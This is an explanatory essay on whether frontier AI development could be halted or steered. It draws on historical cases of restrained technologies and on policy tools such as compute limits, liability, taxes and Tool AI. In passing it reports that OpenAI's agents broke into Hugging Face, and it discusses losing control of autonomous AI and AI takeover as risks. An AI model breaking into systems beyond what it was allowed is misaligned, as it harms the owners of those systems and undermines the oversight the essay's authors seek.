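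These answers work if governments end the halt deliberately. If the treaty collapses because a large country withdraws, nobody will control the pace, and developers will have a new reason to hurry. Carlsmith doubts that a halt could last for decades, because leaders change and secret research on algorithms is hard to detect. He assumes that the computing power needed for a given result halves every eight months, which is slower progress than MIRI estimates. Even at that rate, a secret project with a tenth of a paused leader's computing power would catch up in a little over two years. He thinks a large coalition could maintain the halt for at least a few years, and that those years would be the most valuable for alignment research anyway.

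### Would AI development ever start again?

Others fear the opposite, that AI progress would never recover from a pause. *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, a LessWrong essay by wolajacy (2026), argues that AI progress is driven by investment in the short run and by Moore's law, the steady improvement of computer chips, in the long run. Investment depends on confidence, so a pause would probably bring an "AI winter", a period when money and interest drain away. Restarting would then be difficult, and wolajacy considers never building superintelligence worse than a moderate risk of extinction.

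The researcher Katja Grace, who wants dangerous AI stopped soon, thinks a stop is unlikely to lead to a very long failure to restart development. She argues that if the technology is so valuable, people will not forget about it, and she compares the worry to being on fire and refusing to let anyone put out the flames in case you can never get warm again (Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*). She also questions why the present generation should trust itself with the decision more than it trusts later generations.

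Both could be right about the first ten years, since investors who lost money in a sudden ban might well stay away that long. But AI funding also dried up in the 1970s and the late 1980s, and it returned both times. The essay itself has Moore's law continuing, which would make AI cheaper to develop each year until investors came back. Its argument supports predicting a long delay much better than predicting a permanent one. A permanent halt would more likely come from law, if the treaty's institutions outlived the reasons for them and no government wanted to be the one to lift the ban.

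The effect on investment also depends on the kind of stop. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) describes a pause in which a company would halt its capability research and move its staff to alignment and to products based on existing models. It would resume training if its rivals did not follow. Because the company would keep its customers and engineers, investors would have less reason to withdraw. But the objection about investment remains strong for a global ban lasting decades.

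### Would enforcement lead to tyranny?

Governments that track chips and question scientists to enforce a treaty could turn those powers on critics. Scher and colleagues concede this but think the present course is worse, because a company that built a controllable superintelligence could leave between one and ten people in charge of the world's most powerful technology. Governments already use similar powers to inspect nuclear sites, control exports and restrict the publication of nuclear research. The treaty could limit the new powers through joint control and openness.

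That reply is convincing about chips, which are physical objects made by few companies, but less convincing about research. Carlsmith thinks that to be highly confident that nobody anywhere is secretly improving algorithms would take a surveillance system that is "extremely scary in itself". He also worries that an international ban could push AI development into a single project or leave one military power in charge of enforcement. A national aviation regulator can approve aircraft without building any, but no neutral body exists that the United States and China would both trust with the secrets of their best AI systems.

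The comparison with an uncontrolled race also leaves out milder policies, such as tracking chips and licensing large training runs without policing research. These policies would avoid much of the danger to liberty, but better algorithms would gradually make them ineffective. Part of the choice is therefore whether to accept more surveillance in exchange for a longer halt.

### Could disruption build support for a ban?

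The treaty most lacks political will, and some of its supporters think events could build it. Carlsmith expects opinion to shift as AI affects more people's lives and evidence of the dangers accumulates. An accident has already had some effect, since Amodei cited the Hugging Face attack when he called for a slower pace. Barnett thinks job losses and misuse could offset public enthusiasm for AI. The journalist Brian Merchant does not believe AI will exterminate humanity, but suggests that the fear that it will may strengthen a movement against what technology companies are doing now (Merchant (2026), in *The politics and possibilities of ‘AI could kill us all’*).

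Disruption could also work against a ban. Barnett expects restraint to cause larger visible losses as businesses, armies and households come to rely on AI. Support for a ban may come too late, because developers may have trained the models the treaty is meant to prevent by the time AI has displaced enough people to change an election.

The idea that disruption helps also creates an ethical problem. If anger about lost jobs brings a ban closer, someone who wants the ban has a reason to oppose wage insurance, or at least to do nothing for it. A person who puts the risk of extinction at 10% might think a few bad years for office workers are justified if they lead to a ban. None of these writers recommends this. Carlsmith wants to inform the public and make use of changes in opinion when they come, which does not require anyone to be worse off.

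Letting the harm happen would be wrong even by the reasoning that seems to justify it. Workers would certainly be harmed, without having agreed to it, for an uncertain effect on policy. Angry voters might demand tariffs or a tax on automation rather than training limits, or elect a government that promises to win the AI race. Advocates who let people suffer to make a point would also lose the trust that a decades-long ban depends on. Supporters of the ban can argue for it based on the risk of catastrophe and still support help for displaced workers.

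### What would a stop do to jobs?

Scher and colleagues say that a halt would help prevent mass unemployment, and they hope this will attract people who do not worry about AI takeover. But their treaty would let businesses keep adopting existing AI. A law firm could still replace its paralegals in the year after the ban, and because self-driving cars are exempt, taxi drivers could still lose their work to new systems. The investor Geoff Ralston, who asks developers to stop, wants society to spread today's models more widely and accepts that there may be short-term economic pain (Ralston 2026, in *Stop!*).

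A stop could limit how many kinds of work AI learns to do. In the earlier example, ten million jobs disappear over five years, a million people find new work each year, and the total time out of work is 25 million person-years. Suppose today's AI causes these losses and, without a stop, better AI eliminates another ten million jobs over the following five years. The number of people out of work then peaks at ten million and reaches zero in year 20 instead of year ten, after a total of 100 million person-years. On these numbers, a stop would shorten the social disruption in the strict sense, because the disruption would end sooner and do less total harm.

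That result assumes that people find work as quickly as before. A sudden stop could slow hiring by ending the construction of data centres and lowering share prices. American firms have cut routine jobs mostly during recessions, so in a downturn firms short of money might adopt existing AI faster to save on wages, just when few others were hiring. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* proposes a tax on the use of powerful AI, which would control how fast AI displaces workers more directly than a limit on training would.

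The effect of a stop on office workers also depends on when it happens. If AI still needs people for much of the work, those people keep their jobs and displaced workers have other jobs to move into. A stop that comes after AI can do nearly all of the work leaves in place the technology that replaced the workers.

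## What happened to technologies that were stopped or held back?

A worldwide halt to advanced AI would have no close precedent, but people have often abandoned or delayed technologies that looked valuable at the time. These cases are some evidence about whether people could stop AI, or slow it for long enough to matter.

### How researchers collected the cases

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the long-term effects of AI, looks for "resisted technological temptations", cases where someone could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because it would have harmed others. According to its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, the researchers gather candidates by brainstorming, asking other people and searching the literature, then choose a promising one to study.

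AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists three completed studies, on nuclear power, solar geoengineering and vaccine challenge trials. Solar geoengineering would cool the Earth by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere, and might be worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century. In challenge trials, researchers test a vaccine by deliberately infecting volunteers. Such trials might have sped up covid vaccines by more than a month, but nobody ran one until several vaccines already had approval.

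Korzekwa (2023), in *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project*, concludes that social norms can hold back very valuable technologies, especially when regulators enforce them. A drug company that infected volunteers against the rules might not have survived the scandal. Regulators also have a reason to be cautious, because people blame them for approvals that go wrong and give them little credit for those that go well. But informal norms can collapse quickly. Research on solar geoengineering was close to taboo until Paul Crutzen, an influential climate scientist, published a paper on it in 2006. Within two years, the number of papers on the subject grew more than twentyfold.

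Korzekwa's main doubt is about who would have received the money, because most of the benefit of an earlier vaccine would have gone to the public, not to Pfizer or Moderna. He can't say whether the temptation in such cases was closer to $10 billion or $1 trillion.

Matthijs Maas, a researcher in AI governance, reported a much longer list of about 160 candidate cases, many of which still needed analysis. *Paths Untaken* (2022), his essay for the legal forum Verfassungsblog, describes some of them. The physicist Edward Teller planned a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, but nobody built it. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all gave up radiological "death dust". English investors ignored mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had banned them. Maas concludes that restraint has been more common than one would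 expect from national self-interest, and more common than people expected at the time.

Both collections probably miss many cases, because people tend to forget weapons that were never built. Maas adds that people often assume in hindsight that an abandoned technology could never have worked. Some of his cases, however, may have little to do with restraint. He attributes the decline of early American electric cars to the masculine image of petrol cars, but the batteries of the time were also heavy and gave a short range. Neither collection counts the tempting technologies that went ahead, so they can't be used to estimate how often restraint succeeds. Individual cases are more useful for learning what made restraint work and what people gave up for it.

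### Biological weapons

Several armies once wanted biological weapons as a cheap way to kill people or destroy crops over large areas. But germs act slowly, and a change in the wind can carry them back to the attacker. The United States, which already had nuclear weapons, gave up its offensive programme in 1969. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 then banned the development, production and stockpiling of these weapons, and more than 180 countries have joined it.

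The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its programme, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people, many of them in institutes disguised as civilian laboratories. In 1979, anthrax from a military plant in Sverdlovsk killed at least 66 people, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted the truth only in 1992. South Africa also ran a secret programme in the 1980s, according to Think Global Health. Negotiators tried to add inspections to the treaty, but the United States rejected their draft in 2001, partly to protect its drug companies' secrets.

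The treaty therefore failed to stop the state that most wanted the weapons, but it may have limited the damage. No government has openly used biological weapons in war since the treaty took effect, and Maas counts several biological programmes among his cases because they moved slowly or produced weak weapons. Countries that complied gave up very little, because they could still develop vaccines and had other weapons to deter an attack, but they were exposed to a secret programme for two decades.

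### Heritable genome editing

Heritable genome editing changes the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm, and a resulting child can pass the change on to later generations. Some scientists hoped to use it to remove inherited diseases from families. In 2015, UNESCO's bioethics committee accepted genome editing only for medical purposes and "without enacting modifications for descendants", and warned that heritable changes could renew eugenics (UN News, 2015). By 2020, at least 70 countries prohibited starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo.

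In November 2018, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the embryos of twin girls to make them resistant to HIV. A third gene-edited child was born in 2019. The medical need was weak, because clinics could already wash the sperm of a father with HIV to avoid infecting his child. Other scientists condemned the experiment, and a Chinese court sent He to prison for three years. China later made it a crime to implant edited embryos.

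This restraint has held fairly well for a technique that many laboratories could attempt. By the end of 2025, nobody had announced another birth from an edited embryo. Since 2015, Congress has barred the US drug regulator from considering applications for such work. However, commercial interest has returned, and in 2025 at least one American start-up raised money to study whether embryo editing could safely prevent disease.

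The ban has probably done little harm so far. Most couples who carry an inherited disease can have a clinic test their embryos and implant a healthy one. A few cannot, because every embryo they produce would inherit the disease, and the ban removes their main hope of having a healthy child who is genetically theirs. The ban would do more harm if editing became safe enough to protect children from common illnesses such as heart disease.

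### Nuclear power

Governments and power companies wanted nuclear reactors for reliable electricity that did not depend on imported fuel. Opposition began locally. In the early 1960s, residents of Bodega Bay in California defeated a planned reactor, and similar campaigns grew into national organisations. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) attributes the American slowdown mainly to increasingly strict safety rules, some of which changed while reactors were under construction. Reactors begun in the late 1970s took 2.4 times as long to build as those begun in the 1960s and cost nine times as much. American companies have completed only two reactors that they began after 1978, both in Georgia.

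Regulation was probably not the only cause of the slowdown. Demand for electricity grew more slowly after the 1973 oil crisis, and high interest rates made projects that took ten years to build much more expensive. Fewer orders also gave engineers fewer chances to learn how to build reactors cheaply, which made the next one harder to justify. Korzekwa notes that construction costs had fallen steadily until about 1970 as countries built more reactors.

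AI Impacts estimated the losses from the slowdown by imagining that new nuclear reactors, instead of fossil fuels, supplied a fifth of American electricity, about 800 terawatt-hours a year.

| Source of the electricity | Premature deaths a year | Greenhouse gases a year (tonnes of CO2 equivalent) | Climate damage a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | about 20 | 2 million | $0.1 billion |
| Natural gas | about 2,000 | 400 million | $20 billion |
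| Coal | about 20,000 | 640 million | $30 billion |

Most of the deaths from nuclear power in this estimate come from the evacuation around the Fukushima plant in Japan, not from radiation. Replacing coal with nuclear power would also have saved about $16 billion a year in generating costs. The comparison with coal fits the past better than the present, because coal's share of American electricity fell from 45% in 2010 to 20% in 2022 while gas grew. Even when nuclear power is compared with gas, the slowdown causes about 2,000 extra deaths a year.

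Other countries closed working reactors. Germany decided on its final phase-out in 2011, after the Fukushima accident, and shut its last reactors in April 2023. AI Impacts cites an estimate by the economists Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha that closing half of the country's reactors caused 1,100 additional deaths a year from air pollution and cost $3.4 billion a year in operating expenses and climate damage. They put the benefit, from less nuclear waste and a lower risk of accidents, at about $0.2 billion. Italians voted against nuclear power in 1987, after the Chernobyl disaster, and by 1990 Italy had closed all four of its plants. When a later government planned new ones, 94% of voters rejected them.

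These national decisions lasted for decades but never stopped nuclear power worldwide. France responded to the 1973 oil crisis by building reactors, without a parliamentary debate, and came to get 70% of its electricity from them. China and India are still building them. Some countries that held back are now changing course. Belgium repealed its phase-out law in 2025, and Microsoft agreed in 2024 to buy 20 years of electricity from a reopened reactor at Three Mile Island, the site of America's worst nuclear accident.

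The nuclear case is also a warning for supporters of a halt to AI. People who closed reactors to avoid one danger burned more coal and gas instead, and more people died as a result. A fair account of stopping AI would likewise have to include the harm from going without it, such as diseases that go uncured for longer.

### Mirror life

Many of life's molecules can exist in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a left and a right hand. All known life builds its DNA from right-handed parts and its proteins from left-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. Nobody can make one yet, and *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein, 2026) estimates that it is 10 to 30 years away.

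Mirror bacteria once looked like an exciting project. In February 2019, about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists met to propose bold research for America's National Science Foundation to fund, and chose mirror bacteria as a leading candidate, according to *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*. Public funders in the United States, China and Europe supported early work in the field, according to GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026). Researchers hoped that mirror cells could manufacture long-lasting drugs, because the body breaks down mirror molecules slowly.

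In December 2024, 38 scientists asked everyone to stop trying to create mirror bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in ordinary bacteria (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024, *Confronting risks of mirror life*). They warned that immune systems, which recognise germs by the shape of their molecules, might not react to mirror bacteria, and that the viruses that normally kill bacteria could not infect them. Mirror bacteria might also survive outdoors, because bacteria such as *E. coli* can live on nutrients that have no left- or right-handed form. They might then spread like an invasive species and kill people, animals and plants. Scientists could design them to need a nutrient found only in laboratories, but someone else could remove that safeguard fairly easily. Katarzyna Adamala, the paper's first author, had worked towards mirror cells herself, according to Scientific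 American's *Creating 'Mirror Life' Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*.

The response was fast. In February 2025, nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers signed a statement that nobody should create mirror life unless research convincingly shows that it would not pose severe risks. Two of the 38 scientists wrote in Think Global Health that, as far as they knew, all work aimed at creating mirror bacteria had ended. In July 2026, BBC Science Focus' *Mirror life is a very, very bad idea* reported no known active project. That month, *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) reported that some laboratories had said they aimed to build a mirror cell. These accounts are compatible if those laboratories have since dropped the goal or have not started work on it.

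Binding rules have been slower to arrive. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, recommends starting with an international code of conduct and voluntary commitments, which could prepare the way for regulation. Kalra and colleagues want the United States to promise never to develop mirror life, even if it suspects others of doing so, and to work with China on shared restraint. They think waiting for evidence of danger would be useless, because it might be impossible to contain the first successful experiment.

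Scientists also disagree about which research should be off-limits. *Mirror Image Biology* (National Academies, 2026) summarises a 2025 workshop at which one participant suggested prohibiting a mirror version of the ribosome, the structure that cells use to build proteins. Others thought it was too early to choose safety measures, or suggested that natural barriers might limit progress towards mirror life. The biochemist David Perrin, who doubts the danger, told BBC Science Focus that some mirror molecules have provoked strong immune reactions in animals and that several common antibiotics should work on mirror cells.

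So far, scientists have given up very little. Chemists can make mirror molecules without mirror bacteria, and Adamala and colleagues want that research to continue. The agreement has also lasted only two years, and nobody could have built a mirror bacterium in that time, so it won't really be tested until a laboratory can build one.

### How does frontier AI compare?

| | Biological weapons | Heritable genome editing | Nuclear power | Mirror life | Frontier AI |
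|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military or commercial value | Low for most states | Low so far | High, but much of it goes to the public as cleaner air | Low | Very high, both commercial and military |
| Capable actors | Many states | Many laboratories | Dozens of countries | None yet | A few companies, with others close behind |
| Visibility | Low | Low until someone announces a birth | High | Low, with few warning signs | Mixed: large data centres are visible, but their use is not |
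| Substitutes | Other weapons | Embryo testing | Coal, gas, wind and solar | Chemical production of mirror molecules | Existing and specialised AI, for some uses |
| When people saw harm | In limited use, before the ban | Before use | Mostly after use | Before use | Some after use; a global catastrophe is only a forecast |

Technologies seem to have been given up mainly because they had low value and good substitutes. Biologists could renounce mirror bacteria and keep their drugs, and most generals could renounce anthrax and keep their missiles. Germany and Italy gave up more when they renounced nuclear power, but they could buy coal and gas. If AI development were halted, businesses that rely on AI could keep using today's models, which would replace part of what they lost. They would have no substitute for a future system that could do the work of top scientists, and the prospect of such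 a system attracts much of the investment in AI.

Having few actors capable of developing a technology appears to help restrain it less than one might expect. Many laboratories could edit an embryo, yet almost all have held back, while the Soviet government alone did most to undermine the ban on biological weapons. Being able to see violations matters most when someone has a strong reason to cheat, and the Soviet programme shows what can happen when a treaty has no way to check compliance. Inspectors can easily recognise a nuclear power station under construction, but Korzekwa points out that a data centre training an AI may look much like one updating a search engine. Chip tracking could make AI training easier to detect.

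The cases suggest that people can act before a disaster. Biologists objected to mirror life while it was still hypothetical, and many governments banned the creation of gene-edited babies before anyone had made one. AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* argues that regulation can prevent an invention much more easily than it can stop an existing one from spreading. This favours restrictions on superintelligence, which nobody has built, over attempts to withdraw models that people already use.

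Maas and AI Impacts think this history should make people less pessimistic about restraint. It counts against the claim that valuable technologies always arrive on schedule, and it shows that the pressure to stop can come from scientists, voters or regulators as well as from treaties. But Maas does not expect restraint to be easy with AI. He says earlier technologies were easier to abandon when they needed many steps before they produced benefits, when one institution controlled them or when the public disliked them, and he found these conditions weaker or absent for AI.

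Sceptics can answer that nobody has ever stopped a technology as valuable as AI, and none of these four cases is an exception. Nuclear power comes closest, but the $16 billion a year that Americans could have saved on generation was only about 4% of what they spent on electricity. AI companies expect far larger gains and expect to keep much of the money. Korzekwa adds that restraining AI as successfully as nuclear power might not be enough. Halving the number of reactors roughly halves the risk of an accident, but a single AI system might be able to cause a global catastrophe.

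On this evidence, a partial or national slowdown of AI lasting years is plausible, but a worldwide halt without exceptions would be new. AI developers have no point at which they could stop and still get the products they want, and this may be as large an obstacle as the money. Biologists can develop mirror drugs without building a mirror ribosome, but each more capable AI model is both the next product to sell and a step towards the systems that people fear.

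## How can development be steered without being stopped?

A halt would require AI developers to give up their next products. Steering is meant to let most development continue but change its order, so that protections are in place before the dangers arrive. The idea predates today's AI companies, and people now apply it to AI in several ways that partly conflict.

### Changing the order of inventions

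In *Existential Risks* (2002), Bostrom argued that nobody can reliably prevent a technology with large commercial potential in a world of many independent powers and limited surveillance. He thought people could still affect how fast technologies develop, and perhaps which comes first. He proposed what most writers now call *differential technology development*, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that make other technologies less hazardous. In biology, this would mean promoting vaccines, antiviral drugs, sensors and protective gear while delaying biological weapons. He counted a development as neutral for security if it helps attackers and defenders equally.

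*Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) adapted the idea for research funders and regulators. It separates technologies that increase a risk from three kinds that reduce it. The philosopher Anders Sandberg, one of the team, gives examples of each kind (Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*). Safety technologies modify the risky technology, as carbon capture does for a coal power station. Defensive technologies, such as seat belts, limit the harm without changing the basic technology. Substitutes provide the same benefit with less risk, as solar panels do.

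The approach works only if people can foresee a technology's effects and speed up or delay its arrival. *Risk-sensitive innovation* (Sandbrink et al., 2024), a retitled later version of an earlier paper, concludes that both are sometimes possible. The order of inventions often depends on chance. Sandberg sees no strong reason why vaccines had to come after long sea voyages, and if they had come first, they could have prevented huge epidemics in the Americas.

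Steering also needs less agreement than a ban. A ban can fail if one laboratory among hundreds decides to go ahead, whereas Sandberg points out that a useful vaccine project may need only one funder, even if most wrongly reject it.

### An example: defences against engineered pandemics

AI tools that help scientists design medicines could also help someone design a virus. The aim of steering here is to have good defences in place before anyone can easily get and use such tools.

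The first step is to choose defences that work against viruses nobody has seen before. Todd, in *What would actually reduce AI risk*, suggests regularly sequencing all the genetic material in wastewater and flagging anything growing exponentially. Governments would also stockpile protective equipment for essential workers, and building owners would install air filters and ultraviolet lights that sterilise the air. These are good candidates by Sandberg's criteria, because they act directly on the problem and improve on equipment that already exists.

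The second step is to delay the hazard. Companies that make DNA to order can screen orders for dangerous sequences. Sandberg warns that comparing orders with a list of known pathogens is not enough, so screening needs research too, especially as laboratories get machines that make DNA on site. Developers can also withhold the most dangerous design tools from the public.

No single defence has to be perfect, as long as together they bring the number of people each patient infects below one. Suppose (with invented numbers) that each patient would normally infect three others. If air filtering halves that to 1.5, and 60% of people cut their own transmission by two thirds by wearing masks and staying at home when ill, the number falls to 0.9. Starting from 1,000 cases, the tenth round of infection would then produce about 350 new cases instead of 59 million.

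Steering shortens the dangerous period, which runs from the arrival of the hazard to the arrival of the defences. In the next example, also invented, the hazard rate is 1% a year while people have the design tools but not the defences, and zero at other times.

| | Design tools widely available | Defences in place | Dangerous period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 2029 | 2037 | 8 years | 7.7% |
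| Delay the tools | 2031 | 2037 | 6 years | 5.8% |
| Fund the defences | 2029 | 2033 | 4 years | 3.9% |
| Do both | 2031 | 2033 | 2 years | 2.0% |
| Faster AI, defences no faster | 2027 | 2037 | 10 years | 9.5% |

The last row describes AI that speeds up the design of viruses but not the installation of air filters in schools and offices. If AI sped up both by the same proportion, the gap would shrink, which is one version of the argument that moving faster can reduce risk. The defences also include institutions, because a stockpile of masks is of little use without an agency that can deliver them within days.

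### Defensive acceleration

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, calls his approach d/acc, short for "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration". In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) wants people to build technologies that favour defence over attack, without giving more power to a central authority. His examples include vaccines with openly published recipes, air testers that can detect a new virus, and secure software. He thinks defence and freedom support each other, because people who cannot easily defend themselves tend to end up ruled by the strongest.

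He distrusts central control partly because central authorities can be the source of the danger. For example, he thinks government-funded research may have caused the covid pandemic, and he notes that the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that the virus spreads through the air.

The criticism Buterin found most compelling was that building all these defences might take decades, while superintelligence might arrive within about six years. In that case, speeding up good technologies is not enough, and someone also has to slow the dangerous ones. Buterin would first make people legally liable for the harm their AI does. If he became convinced that liability was too weak, he would want governments to be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for one or two years at a critical time. To make this possible, large AI chips would contain a component that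 shuts them down unless three international bodies renew their approval every week.

That second proposal would in effect pause development or drastically slow it. Buterin's version of steering therefore includes an emergency brake, although he had warned that attempts to slow technology cannot work forever.

### Tools instead of rivals

The physicist Anthony Aguirre sorts AI systems by autonomy (acting without close supervision), generality (working across many fields) and capability. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players of the board game Go, was highly capable but narrow, so people could control it. Aguirre thinks that systems combining two of these properties need careful management, and that nobody should build one that has all three to a high degree.

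*Close the Gates* (Aguirre, 2024) proposed enforcing the line with fixed limits on how much computation is used to train a model and how fast the model runs. Training GPT-4, a leading model of the time, took about 10^25 operations, and Aguirre thought superhuman ability might begin not far above that.

"Tool AI" would still be permitted. Keep The Future Human's *Engineering the future*, a chapter from a later version of the essay, sets two conditions for it. People must make the important decisions, and any autonomous part must come with a guarantee, meaning a figure for the probability of failure and a reason to believe it. Engineers could prove some properties mathematically, such as a working off-switch. Such proofs already worked for short programs, and Aguirre expected AI to extend them to much more complex ones.

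Aguirre thinks humanity would lose "surprisingly little" by stopping at Tool AI, because tools can help the millions of existing scientists. He accepts that cures for some diseases would take longer. He also expects Tool AI to displace many workers over a period of years, so he wants some form of basic income or shared assets.

His plan would steer most AI development and stop one branch of it, but that branch has grown. OpenAI's agents, which broke into Hugging Face, were already fairly general, capable and autonomous. If governments stopped the branch today, they might have to take products away from people who use them, which the history of technology suggests is much harder than preventing an invention.

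### Which kind of AI should come first?

One way to steer AI development is to change the order in which AI's uses transform society. Forethought's *The first type of transformative AI?* (2025) describes three possible paths. On one, AI changes society little until a sudden burst of self-improvement produces superintelligence. On another, AI first speeds up the economy and research, and people learn to manage it by trial and error while many lose their jobs. On the third, AI first improves how people find information, make decisions and coordinate.

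Forethought considers the first path unusually dangerous and would generally prefer that tools for reasoning and coordination come early. Governments would be better prepared for superintelligence if they could forecast the effects of a new model better or check each other's promises more easily. Funders could help by investing in such tools and helping people adopt them. Forethought also argues that people today can predict the early changes better than the later ones, and that only they will get the chance to shape the early ones.

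The same tools could help whoever gets them first to keep power. When Lizka, who co-wrote the article, posted it on the EA Forum, a commenter warned that an authoritarian government could use better strategic insight to entrench itself without the public knowing that the technology existed. Lizka shared the concern. One reply was that wide access would help, because checking whether a proposal concentrates power is often easier than devising one. The reply came with two caveats: people can hide what a proposal does, and better coordination can help a small group collude against everyone else. The case for developing these tools early therefore depends on who gets access to them.

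### AI that gives workers more to do

Acemoglu and Johnson want to steer AI for a different reason. They think wages will recover only if AI creates new tasks for people, as the railways did, and they argue that developers put too much effort into replacing workers and too little into making them more useful. For example, an AI system could answer patients' questions instead of a nurse, or help the nurse diagnose conditions that now require a doctor.

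This kind of steering could reduce social disruption by helping people find new work faster and by reducing job losses. In the earlier example of ten million lost jobs, raising the number of people who find new work from 1 million to 1.5 million a year cut the total time out of work by two thirds. If better-designed AI instead halved the job losses to five million over the same five years, there would be no backlog.

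But a tool that helps a nurse do more could still reduce the number of nurses a hospital needs, unless patients want more care. The tool also may not remain a tool for long, because once a model can guide a nurse through a diagnosis, its next version may need much less of the nurse's help. Acemoglu and Johnson's approach is strongest where people want a human to do the work or where the law requires one.

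These approaches can also conflict. Buterin favours open technology, while Aguirre wants strict limits on releasing powerful models because users can remove the safeguards. Some of the AI that best protects people from cyberattacks may replace the security staff who do that work now.

### What can governments and funders change?

Profit alone will not steer development in the best direction. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, points out that safety is often a public good, which too few people pay for because everyone benefits from it. He adds that Buterin's original essay did not say how to change the market. There are at least six ways to steer development.

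| Lever | What it can change | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Public funding | Which research happens first | Private investment may be far larger |
| Procurement | Which products have a guaranteed buyer | It affects only what governments buy |
| Liability | How carefully people design, use and protect AI systems | A company can't pay for a global catastrophe, and armies are largely exempt |
| Tax | Whether it is cheaper to replace staff or to train them | The same product may do both |
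| Release rules | Who gets a model, when and in what form | Nobody can recall a model that people have downloaded |
| Access to computing power | Who can train or run large models | Better algorithms weaken the limits |

Aguirre wants the American government to run an Apollo-style programme to develop secure and controllable AI, including software with proven security and chips that help enforce limits. Funding can also come from outside government. According to 80,000 Hours, the British start-up incubator Entrepreneur First launched a programme for companies that build defensive technology.

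Buterin suggests extending liability to the owners of any equipment that an AI system takes over during a catastrophic attack. A hospital or a biology laboratory would then have a strong reason to secure its computers. Small organisations would have less reason to do so, because they would go bankrupt before they had paid for the damage.

Rules can also become outdated quickly. California's proposed SB 1047 would have required safety tests for models that cost more than $100 million to train. Buterin notes that within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek had trained a leading model for $6 million.

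Energy patents provide good evidence that inventors respond to incentives. *Induced Innovation and Energy Prices* (Popp, 2002) used American patents from 1970 to 1994 to show that higher energy prices led to more energy-saving inventions. *Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency, and Directed Technical Change* (Aghion, Dechezleprêtre and colleagues, 2016) studied carmakers' patents in 80 countries and found that companies facing higher fuel prices patented more electric, hybrid and hydrogen technology and less combustion-engine technology. Companies also tended to keep inventing in the fields they already knew, so an early change of direction can have lasting effects.

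Learning through production can add to these effects. Sandberg reports that the price of solar panels has fallen by about 20% with each doubling of the total number shipped. At that rate, ten doublings cut the price by almost 90%. Public support can therefore make an expensive technology cheap enough that it no longer needs support.

Steering AI with taxes and subsidies would be harder than steering fuel use. A petrol pump measures the fuel to be taxed, but there is no agreed measure of how dangerous an AI model is or how many jobs it replaces. AI companies also expect such large profits from general-purpose systems that a modest subsidy for other kinds of AI may have little effect.

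### When safe and dangerous uses share a base

A model that writes better code can repair a hospital's software or break into it. Much of the progress in AI comes from general improvements of this kind, so a government that pays for "defensive" AI may also be paying for attacks. Sandberg himself says differential technology development is less likely to work for general-purpose technologies, because their effects are unpredictable and mixed. Even safety research can have mixed effects, since a method that makes AI follow instructions more reliably also makes it easier to sell.

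People who favour steering can reply that it is possible to help defenders without separating the underlying abilities, by giving them access to a new model before everyone else or paying for steps that AI does not speed up, such as installing air filters. Early access works best when defenders need a limited time to prepare. A few months might be enough to repair the most important software but would do little to improve ventilation in a country's schools.

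Loss of control is harder to deal with this way. Defences against viruses and hackers can improve after each attack, but Todd describes losing control of a powerful autonomous AI as a mistake that people can make only once. The protective technology here is mainly alignment research, which has to be good enough before the first such system exists. Researchers may also need fairly advanced models to do that work, which would limit how far alignment research can get ahead of AI capabilities.

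### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge's *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) describes a problem for anyone who wants to guide a technology. Early on, people can easily change it but do not know what harm it will do. By the time they know, it is so much a part of daily life that changing it is slow and expensive.

Sandberg gives two examples of how badly people can judge a technology in advance. When someone asked Hiram Maxim whether his machine gun would make war more terrible, he answered that it would make war impossible. In the 1960s, Soviet censors saw no military value in the physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev's work on surfaces that do not reflect radar, so they let him publish it. American engineers later used it to build stealth bombers.

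Some dangers are much easier to foresee than others. Sandberg thinks prediction is more reliable when the risk comes from a defining feature of the technology, or when the technology improves in small steps or spreads slowly. Anyone could foresee that nuclear weapons would be far more destructive than ordinary bombs, or that language models that write fluently would help fraudsters. People also disagree less about what makes a technology safer than about whether it is good.

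Collingridge's own answer was to prefer technologies that people can still correct after mistakes come to light. For AI, this would favour models that run on a company's computers, where the company can change or withdraw them, over models that anyone can download. It would also favour businesses that keep enough trained staff to work without an AI system for a while. But downloadable models protect users from depending on a few companies, and staff who can take over at short notice are expensive.

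AI is now at both stages of the dilemma. Many uses of today's models are already hard to reverse, but nobody has built superintelligence, whose main danger comes from its defining feature, an intelligence far beyond our own. We can therefore start steering it without more evidence about its side effects, although people still disagree about how likely a catastrophe is.

### Could steering become an excuse for racing?

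A company can fund some safety research, call its work steering and still build more dangerous models as fast as it can. The theory can seem to justify this speed. In 2002, Bostrom wanted superintelligence early because it could help defend against other dangers, such as self-replicating nanomachines, thereby "shortening the period of vulnerability". Amodei makes a similar argument about defences against cyberattacks.

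Buterin and Todd both reply that steering should come with a way to slow down. Todd wants governments to agree in advance on how an international slowdown would work, so that they can act quickly when it has political support. Even an extra year at the start of recursive self-improvement could greatly reduce the risk with little downside. Whether rivals would keep such an agreement is a separate problem.

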